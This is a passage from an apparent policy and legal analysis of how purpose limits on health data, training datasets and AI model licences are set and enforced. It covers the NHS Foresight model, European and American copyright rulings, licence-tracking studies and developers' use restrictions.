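In August 2026 the researchers released a preprint about the project, which was still on hold. According to medConfidential's quotations from the preprint, they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, and had run first tests, but had not yet asked to export the results. medConfidential asks how NHS England could then state on its web page that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits". NHS England may have meant only that the idea was promising. But outsiders could not test such statements or find out what the model could do, because of the same control that kept the model from leaking.

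### Was it Covid-19 research?

The researchers have a case that their work stayed within the Covid-19 limit. According to the preprint, they evaluated predictions of "direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes". The pandemic harmed many people who never caught the virus, for example by delaying a cancer diagnosis, so a model of its effects has to cover far more than infections. Tomlinson's point about training data also applies, since a model can't predict how Covid-19 affects people with a rare disease unless its training data includes them. And NHS England's page lists uses "beyond COVID-19-related research" as a future aim, which implies that NHS England considered the existing work to be within the limit.

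Critics can use the same sentence as evidence that the team was building a general tool from the start. The list of applications on the developers' poster includes forecasting demand for care and sorting patients by risk, but doesn't mention Covid-19. The phrase "indirect outcomes" is also very broad, because almost any illness between 2020 and 2023 might count. medConfidential also says the project broke the "no surprises" requirement of the Caldicott Principles, the health service's rules on confidential information. The GPs' reaction supports that claim, whatever the correct legal answer is.

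The training records probably would not show which aim the team had, since either could have led it to choose the same 57 million histories. The best evidence of a wider purpose is what the developers said in public. But researchers often advertise uses they only hope for, and this team could have meant to seek a new approval before trying any of them.

As the preprint describes them, the tests fit the declared purpose reasonably well. It is less clear whether building a model with much wider abilities also fits it. Foresight may have complied if the purpose limit covers only what people do with a model, but if it also covers what they build, the developers' stated ambitions are strong evidence that they did not comply.

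The GDPR might not have been the strictest limit, because it allows data to be reused for research. The Covid-19 restriction came from the government directions for collecting the records and from the agreement with the consortium. A project could therefore pass the GDPR's compatibility test and still break the terms on which the researchers got the data.

Foresight is a single case that became public because its developers announced it, so we can't tell from it how common purpose drift is in secure environments. The GPs might never have noticed a quieter project. medConfidential counts more than 100 other projects that went through HDR UK's process and accepts that some will have been fine. The case also doesn't show whether the environment would prevent deliberate theft, because nobody has accused the Foresight team of trying to take the model out.

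### Two other sets of pandemic data

A restriction to Covid-19 purposes has held for another dataset from the pandemic, in which the health service compiled its best estimate of each patient's ethnicity from several sources. In June 2026 NHS England briefed its data advisers on the remaining Covid-19 datasets. The minutes, NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2026), record that nobody may use the ethnicity data for other purposes unless NHS England collects it again under a new legal basis. The advisers were disappointed because they considered the data a rich source for other research.

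NHS England could apply this limit without working out anyone's motives, because it holds the dataset and can refuse an application that isn't about Covid-19. The rule would be harder to apply to an application like Foresight's, which was nominally about Covid-19 but had much broader aims. The minutes record the rule but not whether every project with access has followed it.

The government changed the purpose of the GP data. In February 2026 the Health Secretary issued a direction that opened the pandemic collection to UK Biobank, which stores volunteers' health data. medConfidential's *A Warning for Experts by Experience* calls this breaking a promise to patients. It notes that existing opt-outs still apply, and that GPs were told they need take "no action" even though they would have to tell their patients.

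There is a reasonable case for the direction. The government had presented the plan as one for "consented cohorts", people who agreed to take part in research, and many of them probably want scientists to have their full records. On that basis, the direction would not cover a model like Foresight, which used the records of people who never volunteered. But patients who allowed the 2020 collection because it was only for Covid-19 have learned that a minister can change such a limit later. The new use is lawful, so an auditor would find no breach.

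Once UK Biobank has the records, enforcing the purpose limit depends on its own controls. medConfidential says that copies of UK Biobank data leaked online and that UK Biobank's supposedly secure platform had a function for downloading everything. UK Biobank says it follows the Five Safes. NHS England's environment apparently kept the Foresight model from leaving, but another host may enforce the same framework less strictly.

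### The American rule on genomic models

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) restricts the sharing of some models, whatever their purpose. Scientists must apply for access to its controlled human genomic data, and each approval covers a specific research use. In 2025 the NIH told approved users that they may not share generative AI models trained on this data, because the models might reveal information about the people it came from.

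NHS England's agreement for Foresight went further than the NIH's ban on sharing, because it limited the model's use as well as its location. The NIH's ban is easier to apply, since an inspector who finds the weights on a public website doesn't need to know why the scientist posted them. The ban is meant to protect privacy, but it would also stop most reuse of models by outsiders. However, it does not stop an approved scientist from using the model for an unapproved study.

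The NIH is also less able than NHS England to detect a breach. Many approved scientists download the data to their own institution's computers and train their models there, so they could send a copy to a colleague without using any NIH system. NHS England's staff would have had to approve the export.

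## Court rulings on purpose in copyright law

Copyright courts usually have to decide the purpose of a copy years after someone made it, whereas the NIH tells scientists in advance what they may do with a model. European judges have mostly relied on publicly available information, such as an association's charter, the price of a dataset or the terms of a website. American judges have also read developers' internal messages, because US procedure forces companies to hand them over.

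### LAION and the photograph

LAION is a German non-profit association that compiles datasets for AI. In 2021 its software collected the web addresses of images, downloaded each image and checked whether it matched its accompanying text. LAION then published 5.85 billion pairs of links and descriptions, free of charge and without the images. One link led to a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke on the site of a stock photo agency, whose terms forbade automated downloading. Kneschke sued LAION for downloading that picture.

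The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024, and the Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. Both held that the download fell under the German version of Article 3, the research exception. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, the first court found a research purpose because LAION offered the dataset to scientists for free. That court considered it irrelevant that companies could also train on the dataset or that LAION pursued no research questions of its own.

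The appeal court looked more closely at the work. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* reports that the judges considered compiling a dataset with new filtering methods to be applied research in itself. They treated the purpose as non-commercial because LAION's statutes make it a non-profit and it gives its results away. An association that wanted to supply companies could have adopted the same statutes and published the same links as one that wanted to help scientists, so the courts' test does not distinguish between them.

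Kneschke also argued that companies were behind LAION. Some of its members worked for Google or Stability AI, it had received outside computing power, and there had been a $5,000 payment for access to data. The appeal court held that none of this amounted to the "decisive influence" that can rule out the research exception, because it gave no company control over the research agenda. An employee of a technology firm counts only if they steer the association on the firm's behalf, which is hard for an outsider to prove because the evidence would probably be in emails and minutes. Kneschke would also have needed to show that a company got preferential access to the results, and no company gets that from a dataset everyone can download.

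Much of the case turned on who had to prove what:

| Question | Who had to prove it | What the appeal court found |
|---|---|---|
| Had anyone reserved the rights in the photograph? | LAION had to prove that nobody had | The agency had, and Kneschke could rely on its reservation |
| Could machines read the reservation in 2021? | Kneschke | He had not proved it |
| Did a company have decisive influence over LAION? | Kneschke | He had not proved it |

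The reservation mattered because the appeal court also approved the download under Article 4, the exception for mining by anyone. The agency had written its ban in ordinary English, and the judges asked whether widely available software could reliably interpret such a sentence in late 2021. Kneschke's example of ChatGPT did not help him because OpenAI released it a year later. He also argued that someone could easily have programmed a suitable tool in 2021, but he raised this too late for the court to consider. Because the judges looked at the software available in 2021, the same sentence might be a valid reservation today. A Danish court has already accepted a clear notice on an ordinary web page, according to Wolters Kluwer's *EU copyright law roundup*.

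Lawyers disagree about whether the ruling covers AI training. Bird & Bird read it as extending the mining exception to the training of generative models. Technology's Legal Edge says the judges expressly limited their ruling to comparing images with descriptions, and Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025) also says that the ruling does not cover training. The narrower reading seems safer, because the dispute was about one download for a dataset and the court did not need to rule on training. Kneschke appealed again, and the Federal Court of Justice, which could overturn the Hamburg rulings, scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026 (dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026)).

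### Data laundering

In 2022 the technology writer Andy Baio used the term "data laundering" for an arrangement in which a university or non-profit collects material for research, which the law treats generously, and a company then trains a commercial product on it. One of Baio's examples was Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion, which was trained on part of LAION's dataset. Stability had paid for some of LAION's computing. Baio's other example was a video generator from Meta, trained partly on ten million clips that Oxford researchers had gathered from the stock library Shutterstock.

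The objection is especially strong in the EU, where a photographer's reservation of rights can stop a company but not a research organisation. LAION recommends using the images only for research, according to the lecture slides *Copyright and wrong*, but its Creative Commons licence does not require this.

The legal reply is that the exception covers a particular copy, and the next person to copy the work needs their own legal basis. This fits LAION's dataset well because it contains only links, so a company that wants to train on the pictures has to download them all again. LAION's research status does not pass to the company with the links, so the company would normally have to rely on Article 4 and respect any valid reservation in force when it downloads.

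That answers the legal objection better than the practical one. Kneschke could find the link in LAION's public dataset, but a company keeps its downloads on its own servers. The company also benefits from LAION's collecting and filtering without paying for it, and copyright law doesn't prevent this.

The reply is weaker if the non-profit trains a model and hands over the weights. The company then copies only the weights, so a rightholder has to show that the weights contain a copy of the work. In November 2025, two courts reached different conclusions about whether a model's weights contained such copies. The Munich Regional Court held in GEMA v OpenAI that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics of nine German songs, because ChatGPT produced them in response to simple prompts and they were too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance. The High Court in London held in Getty Images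 v Stability AI that Stable Diffusion's weights do not store copies of photographs. Getty obtained permission to appeal on that point.

The two results may differ partly because only the German claimant had near-verbatim output to show the judges. The depression detector would be a hard case for any claimant. If the hospital trained it on a broadcaster's interviews under Article 3 and then gave the weights to the recruitment company, the broadcaster would have only a score for each voice to compare with its recordings.

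### Like Company v Google

The first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, could have settled whether the mining exception covers training. In that case, Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, says Google trained its Gemini models on the sites' articles and reproduced the articles in the chatbot's answers.

Its example was a July 2023 story about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026) recounts in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that a user asked Gemini to summarise the article, and Gemini gave the dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned. An answer like that is very weak evidence of whether Gemini was trained on the article. Gemini could have fetched the article from the web when the user asked, or invented a story from the question, which named the singer,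 the dolphins and the lake.

Several commentators had noticed the problem before the hearing. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in Lake Balaton* (2025) argued that the Hungarian court had misdescribed the technology and so made training look like the central issue. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, called the reference "factually murky" in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*. The IPKat's *CJEU receives first referral on chatbots and copyright* (2025) pointed out that a claimant must prove the defendant's text derives from theirs, which may be difficult.

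*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), delivered on 3 November 2026, advises the court not to answer the two questions about training. An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the judges. Maciej Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He added that the press publishers' right covers only the "online use" of a press publication, which does not include training, and that Like Company was not claiming copyright in the articles.

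He went on to discuss training anyway, while warning that his view on such hypothetical matters was sometimes provisional. In his analysis, training involves copying, but the mining exception generally permits it. Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case* reports that Like Company had argued that Google could not use the exception because the training was not for legitimate scientific research. Article 4 contains no such requirement, so even conclusive proof that Google had a commercial purpose would not have helped the publisher on this point.

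In Szpunar's view, whether a developer may use a work depends on how it got the work and whether the rightholder objected. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, explains that a developer may not gather material from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries, or get around technical protection. Rightholders can object in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should not access. Szpunar thought even a sentence in a site's terms might be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it, which is close to the Hamburg appeal court's position.

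The opinion's economic reasoning also has difficulties. EU law requires that an exception not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work. Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences exists and that free training would reduce its revenue, yet concludes that there is no conflict. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counted 34 statements in the opinion about the market, 18 of them unsourced. Schrepel does not say they are wrong, and notes that several are standard.

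One of Schrepel's objections directly concerns purpose. Szpunar believes publishers can bargain because they can block chatbots' crawlers, but he also notes that Google uses the same crawlers for its search engine. A publisher that blocks them may disappear from search results. A site therefore needs a signal that lets it allow crawling for search and refuse it for chatbots. Google has one called Google-Extended, and Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to honour a common signal against training, though it does not cover articles that a chatbot fetches to answer a question.

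Such a signal makes the rightholder's wishes clear but does little to help verify that they were followed. A website owner can tell from the site's logs that a crawler fetched a page, but not whether the page went into a search index or a training set.

The judges have begun deliberating and do not have to follow the opinion. If they follow it, they will make no binding ruling on training, and the lack of evidence in one Hungarian case will have delayed an answer for the whole EU. The CJEU's press release on the opinion, *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), gives no date for the judgment.

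### Copies for training and copies for a library

American copyright law has no exception for text and data mining. Judges instead decide whether copying is fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. In 2023 the Supreme Court stressed that the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. Judges must therefore decide what counts as a separate use.

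By July 2025, two American courts had accepted that AI training could be fair use (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Both sat in the same federal district in California and ruled within days of each other, but they differed on how to divide the copying into separate uses.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors sued the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. It had also bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Judge William Alsup considered the uses separately:

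- Copying books to train language models was fair use, because the models learned from the books to produce something very different.
- Scanning the printed books was fair use, because Anthropic had paid for them and was replacing a paper copy with a digital one.
- Keeping pirated books in a permanent, general-purpose library was not fair use, whatever Anthropic later did with some of them.

The evidence for the third point came from Anthropic's own records, which showed that it wanted to keep the books indefinitely, including those it had decided not to train on. A company that had deleted each file after training would have been harder to catch and might have had a better defence. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book for nearly half a million books, and to destroy the pirated files. It did not have to delete any models, unlike the companies that the FTC ordered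 to destroy theirs.

In Kadrey v. Meta, Meta had similarly downloaded books by the 13 plaintiffs from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. The plaintiffs wanted Judge Vince Chhabria to assess the downloading separately from the training. He refused, and considered the downloads in light of their purpose, which was training. On that basis he ruled for Meta, although he left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated files with others while downloading them.

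Chhabria said the authors had lost because of their evidence. Even prompts designed to extract the books got no more than 50 words from Llama. He thought the authors' best argument was that a flood of machine-written books would damage the market for theirs, but they had barely developed it. He also suspected that training without permission would be unlawful in many cases.

Alsup's approach better supports a purpose limit. If each copy needs its own justification, a developer cannot rely on one acceptable purpose to excuse everything it does with a file. Chhabria's approach reflects how people ordinarily act, since they download books in order to do something with them. But it lets the developer's final aim excuse the earlier steps, and the developer is the one who knows what that aim was.

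A third trial court had already ruled against a developer. In Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, Ross had used Thomson Reuters's summaries of court decisions to train a competing legal search tool. Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled in Delaware in February 2025 that this was not fair use. The tool was not a generative model, and the judge gave more weight to the competing product than to the training. These are all trial court rulings, so other judges do not have to follow them.

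### Britain and Japan

Britain's research exception, section 29A of its copyright act, comes closest to a purpose limit that still applies after a work is copied. Someone with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. Using the copy for anything else, or giving it to someone else without permission, infringes copyright. A British research group could not lawfully give a company photographs it had copied under the exception without permission, although the section does not mention models trained on them. The rule applies only to copying in Britain. Getty dropped its claim about Stable Diffusion's training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training had taken place there.

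Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act allows people to use a work, even commercially, if their purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses nor to let others enjoy them. Analysing data is the standard example. The article does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. In guidance from 2024, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs says that a developer who trains a model to reproduce the creative expression in its training data also has the purpose of enjoyment, and so loses the protection. Frequent close imitations in a model's output can count as evidence of that purpose. This gives courts one of the few rules for inferring a training purpose from a finished model, though it works only for purposes that show up in the output.

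### Where the evidence comes from

The strongest tool available to American claimants is discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents. In the *New York Times* case against OpenAI, the newspaper's experts searched the training data on computers that OpenAI provided and controlled. They had spent more than 150 hours searching by November 2024, when OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of their results. Through discovery, claimants can get access to the training data, the code and the staff's messages, which is nearly everything an auditor would need to check purpose. But discovery is slow and expensive, claimants need a plausible case to reach it, and confidentiality orders keep much of the material from everyone else.

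European claimants usually get less evidence from defendants. A 2004 EU directive lets a court order a defendant to produce specific evidence if the claimant has presented reasonably available evidence for the claim. A photographer who suspects that a company trained a model on a photograph, but has found no trace of it, may never meet that condition. Statistical tests for training data could perhaps provide this initial evidence, but the developer could challenge the results because of the tests' error rates.

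According to Cornelißen, Szpunar's answer to the problem is the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. For models already on the market before that date, developers have until August 2027. The European Commission's template asks developers to name large public datasets and list the web domains from which they took the most material, generally the top 10%. A national newspaper's site could well be on such a list, but a photographer's small website probably would not. A listing also does not prove that a particular article remained in the training data after the developer filtered it.

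The summary describes where data came from but not why anyone collected it. A developer can name LAION's dataset without telling the public whether it checked for reservations before downloading the images. The duty doesn't apply to LAION itself, because LAION published a dataset and not a model.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through queries or its source code, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for giving incorrect answers. These powers give it much better access than a rightholder has. But the act's recitals say the Commission's AI Office should not check the training data work by work for copyright compliance, so the office is unlikely to tell an individual author whether their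 book was in the dataset.

National lawmakers could help claimants. In an opinion on a Belgian law, Szpunar accepted that a state may require online services to give publishers the information they need to calculate a fair payment, as long as the publishers keep it confidential (CJEU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026)). A similar duty could cover AI training, which the Belgian law does not address.

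A group of French senators went further in December 2025. Under their bill, courts would presume that a developer had used a work if some indication made this plausible, and the developer would have to prove that it hadn't. An honest developer with good records could do so fairly easily, perhaps with a hash of its dataset. A developer without records would be at risk even if it had never used the work, so the rule would also give developers a strong reason to keep records.

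## Field studies of dataset and model licences

Under the French bill, a court would first need some sign that a developer had used a work. People who build on published datasets and models often leave such signs by naming them in papers, model descriptions and code. Researchers have used these mentions to track licences as the datasets and models are reused. Terms that limit purpose usually disappear from the licence labels within one or two steps of reuse, and developers have rarely gone to court to enforce them.

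### Face datasets after their withdrawal

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, tracked the use of three image datasets for face and person recognition: Labeled Faces in the Wild, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC. They listed the papers that cited each dataset, or any dataset or model derived from it, and read a sample of 946 to see which had used the data.

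The creators of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC withdrew them in April 2019, after criticism of how they had gathered the images and how others were using them. In a sample of about a fifth of the citing papers, Peng and colleagues found that papers published in 2020 still used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times, and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. Earlier, in *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan had counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its withdrawal.

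Much of this was probably not deliberate defiance. Neither creator clearly told people to stop using the data. Microsoft, which had released MS-Celeb-1M, told reporters only that "the research challenge is over". The official copy of the licence went offline with the dataset, so someone who later got MS-Celeb-1M from a file-sharing site might never have seen that it was for non-commercial research only.

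The limit on purpose weakened further once people trained models on the data. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Only 3 kept the non-commercial condition, while the other 18 had licences that allow commercial use. Nine more repositories allowed commercial use of models trained on ImageNet, which also has non-commercial terms.

A company that trained a commercial model on ImageNet would fairly clearly break those terms. The terms do not rule out downloading a model that someone else has trained on ImageNet, which gives the company much the same benefit. Peng and colleagues found 14 online posts asking whether this was legal. One person replied that nearly everyone assumes data licences don't reach the models "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". The researchers call this evidence anecdotal, but better evidence of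 what companies do in private is hard to get.

Companies also obtained restricted data directly. According to *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020), 69% of the images in another face collection, MegaFace, had licences that prohibited commercial use, yet citations show that companies had the dataset. The companies may have used it only for research, but its creators had no ready way to find out.

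### From dataset to model to application

Many users of a dataset never see its correct licence. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traced the sources and licence terms of 1,858 datasets for fine-tuning language models, drawn from 44 collections. It found licence omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50% on widely used hosting sites. The wrong labels often allowed more than the creators had intended.

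In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences into finished software. They collected data on about 365,000 datasets and 1.6 million models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing both. They then searched GitHub for Python programs that used any of 9,112 popular models, and analysed the code to exclude programs that only mentioned a model in a comment. Finally, they compared each model's licence with the licence of each program that used it.

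The two licences conflicted in 128,568 of 362,424 pairs, or 35.5%. The results were worst for AI-specific licences, which often forbid certain uses. Only 0.4% of the programs that used a model with such a licence had a licence of the same kind.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on one rule. Jewitt and colleagues assume that a program must repeat the terms of an AI-specific licence even if the programmer's own code has a different licence. They found conflicts in only 1.1% of pairs when they used the compatibility rules from an earlier study, and in 3.2% when they used the EU's rules. A program that downloads a model when it runs doesn't contain a copy of the model, so the programmer may well be free to choose any licence for the code. The study is therefore better evidence that people who receive these programs don't learn of the restrictions than that a third of the programmers broke the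 law.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one item had no known licence. In the other 87,639 chains, permissive licences, which allow nearly any use, were kept from the dataset to the application 95.1% of the time. No type of licence with stricter obligations was kept more than 7% of the time. The licence for StarCoder, a model for writing code, forbids certain uses, but it was missing from 314 of the 321 StarCoder applications with a known licence.

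These audits rely on licence labels, so they can also miss restrictions that the labels omit. Jewitt and colleagues count ImageNet among the datasets with no known licence, although its access terms restrict its use. A program that checks only labels cannot detect those terms, and most people who download a model trained on the images probably don't see them either.

Developers also fail to pass on licence documents when the licence sets no limit on purpose. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked datasets and models with permissive labels such as MIT, which still require users to pass on the licence text and copyright notice. The licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. When a model did come with complete documents, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept its notice. Keeping a text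 file takes almost no effort, so habit and ignorance probably explain more of these omissions than any wish to escape obligations.

Software could correct many of these labels. In their 2025 study, Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that found a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and programs. Better labels would help honest users follow the terms, but would not stop anyone who chose to ignore them.

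### What the audits cannot see

The audits depend on what people publish. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, and nobody knows whether developers who don't declare it respect licences more or less than those who do. The samples also favour popular models and include only applications that can be found by searching GitHub.

Most importantly, these studies leave out private use. A recruitment company that runs a research-only model on its own servers has no reason to publish its code, which could reveal the breach. Tests of whether one model was derived from another could expose some of these companies, but only if an outsider can query the product.

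The audits also do not show whether anyone did what a licence forbids. Perhaps none of the 314 applications that dropped StarCoder's licence is used for anything it prohibits, and an application that reproduces every clause could still be used for surveillance.

### How use restrictions pass from one user to the next

OpenRAIL is the open version of the Responsible AI Licences, which require each recipient to impose the same restrictions on the next. The version released with Stable Diffusion forbids using the model to give medical advice, among other uses. Users must also include its restrictions in any agreement for a derived model, which the licence defines to include a new model trained on Stable Diffusion's outputs to imitate it.

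Meta's licence for Llama refers to a separate acceptable use policy, and anyone who distributes the model or something built on it must supply a copy of the licence. If a user breaches any term, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. Stable Diffusion's licence has no such general termination clause. It permits only uses that comply with its terms and reserves the developer's right to restrict forbidden uses remotely, though that right has little practical effect once the weights are on someone else's computer.

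If a user agreed to the terms and broke them, the developer can sue for breach of contract. It may also be able to sue for copyright infringement, but American courts allow this only if the broken term limits the copyright permission itself.

The people a restriction is meant to protect normally cannot sue under it. Suppose the hospital published its depression detector under OpenRAIL, a start-up passed the model on without the terms, and a recruiter used it to reject an applicant. The applicant has no contract with anyone in the chain. The hospital has a contract with the start-up but not with the recruiter, so it would probably need a copyright in the weights to stop the recruiter.

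### Whether developers own anything to license

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that developers probably have no copyright in model weights under American law, which requires a human author. The US Copyright Office does not treat someone who prompts an AI to make an image as the image's author, and compares them to a person giving instructions to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think training is similar, because developers choose the data and the method but not the billions of resulting numbers. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

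Software companies own copyright in compiled programs, which, like model weights, are long strings of numbers that hardly anyone can read. Henderson and Lemley answer that weights are different because a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights.

They consider several other possible claims:

- A developer could say that the weights embody a dataset it compiled. But developers mostly collect data automatically, which may involve too little creative selection, and the United States has no separate right in databases, unlike the EU.
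- It could say that the weights contain copies of text it owns. It would then be adopting the argument that authors use against AI companies.
- It could rely on copyright in the software that runs the model. This is the most plausible claim, but users can easily switch to other software.
- It could claim the model's outputs. These have the same problem of authorship, and most developers give users whatever rights exist in them.

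A licence may be enforceable as a contract even where copyright does not protect the material, because people can promise not to do things they would otherwise be free to do. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), an American appeals court enforced a licence that limited a buyer to non-commercial use of a telephone directory on disc, a restriction very close to a purpose limit on data, even though copyright did not protect the listings. Other courts have refused to enforce terms that forbid copying what copyright law leaves free, on the ground that federal copyright law overrides state contract law, so the result depends partly on which court hears the case. A ban on using a model for surveillance may have a better chance of being enforced than a ban on copying it, because copyright does not regulate surveillance.

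A contract binds only those who agreed to it, and someone who gets a model's weights from an unofficial site may never have accepted any terms.

Jewitt and colleagues are more confident that licences can be enforced for models built into applications, because American courts have treated the conditions of open-source licences as enforceable. But the leading decision, from 2008, concerned code that programmers had written, so it does not settle whether model weights have an author, which Henderson and Lemley doubt.

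As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued over its responsible use terms. They note that people had openly used image generators such as Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without consent, which the terms would forbid. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue operators of websites offering such images, but under California's unfair competition law, not a licence. The lack of lawsuits by developers is only weak evidence that they would lose, because they may also want to avoid the expense and publicity.

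Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to ban harmful uses directly. Legislators can also require developers to include a licence term and enforce it. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, requires developers to make licensees keep a function that marks content as AI-generated, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it.

### Llama and the Chinese military

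In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a chatbot for military use on an early version of Meta's Llama. Their paper described fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 military dialogues. Meta's acceptable use policy forbids military use and espionage.

Meta said that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and contrary to its policy. It also said that a single, outdated model was irrelevant given how much China was investing in AI. Meta could have terminated the licence, but it would have had to rely on the Academy to delete its own copy. Within days, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US defence agencies and their contractors for work that its policy otherwise forbade.

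The breach became public because the researchers named Llama in a paper. A military team that published nothing could have done the same work unnoticed. The paper does not show that the army deployed the chatbot or gained much from it.

### Training on a competitor's answers

Several developers forbid customers from using a model's answers to train a competing model. Henderson and Lemley quote such terms from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The licence for Llama 2 had a similar term, which Meta dropped in a later version. People ignored these bans early on. In 2023, for example, Stanford researchers trained a small model called Alpaca using Llama's weights and answers from an OpenAI model.

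In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this on a much larger scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, in some cases with confirmation from other companies. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month.

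These records give a hosted provider far better evidence than Meta had about Llama, but they are the accuser's own, and outsiders cannot check them. They record what the accounts asked for, but not how anyone used the answers. To prove that a competitor trained on the answers, Anthropic would need the competitor's training records or a test of the finished model, such as a check for a watermark.

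Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be even less willing to enforce these terms than bans on harmful uses, partly because competition law may forbid them. A competitor can also avoid agreeing to the terms by collecting answers that other people have posted online. Henderson and Lemley have little sympathy for the developers, who trained their own models on other people's work, generally without permission, and now want to stop others from training on their models' outputs.

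### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was about whether a customer would accept any purpose limit. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In 2025 the Department began using versions called Claude Gov, which had fewer restrictions than the public models. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

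The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the restriction on the Department's use of Anthropic's models as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, and it could not change a model or shut it down after delivery. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

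In autumn 2025 the Department asked for a new term that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. The Department held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. That concern is reasonable, especially if an officer might have to ask a company for an exception during an operation, as one official said Anthropic had proposed.

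Anthropic refused the new term on 26 February 2026. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk. He relied on a statute aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

In its written reasons, the Department complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. An official later explained that an Anthropic executive had commented on one operation to a software vendor. The record does not show what worried the executive, and Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. But a company that cannot see how a customer uses its model can check compliance with its terms only by asking someone, and here the Department treated a question as a sign of hostility.

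On 27 August 2026, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it publicly, although the Department was free to choose another supplier. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Department on 25 September, in a separate challenge under a different statute. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that one judge dissented and that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant it. Neither case is about whether the Department broke Anthropic's terms, so neither is likely to settle whether a developer could enforce such terms.

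### Released weights and hosted services

Anthropic never published the weights of Claude Gov, but after delivery it had little more control over them than Meta has over Llama. A developer's control depends more on who operates the computers that run the model than on whether the weights are secret.

| Arrangement | What the developer can see | How it can respond to a forbidden use |
|---|---|---|
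| Published weights, such as Llama | What users publish or others report | Terminate the licence, send takedown requests or sue |
| Weights running on a customer's systems, such as Claude Gov | What the customer or its contractors disclose | Terminate the contract, sue or refuse to supply newer models |
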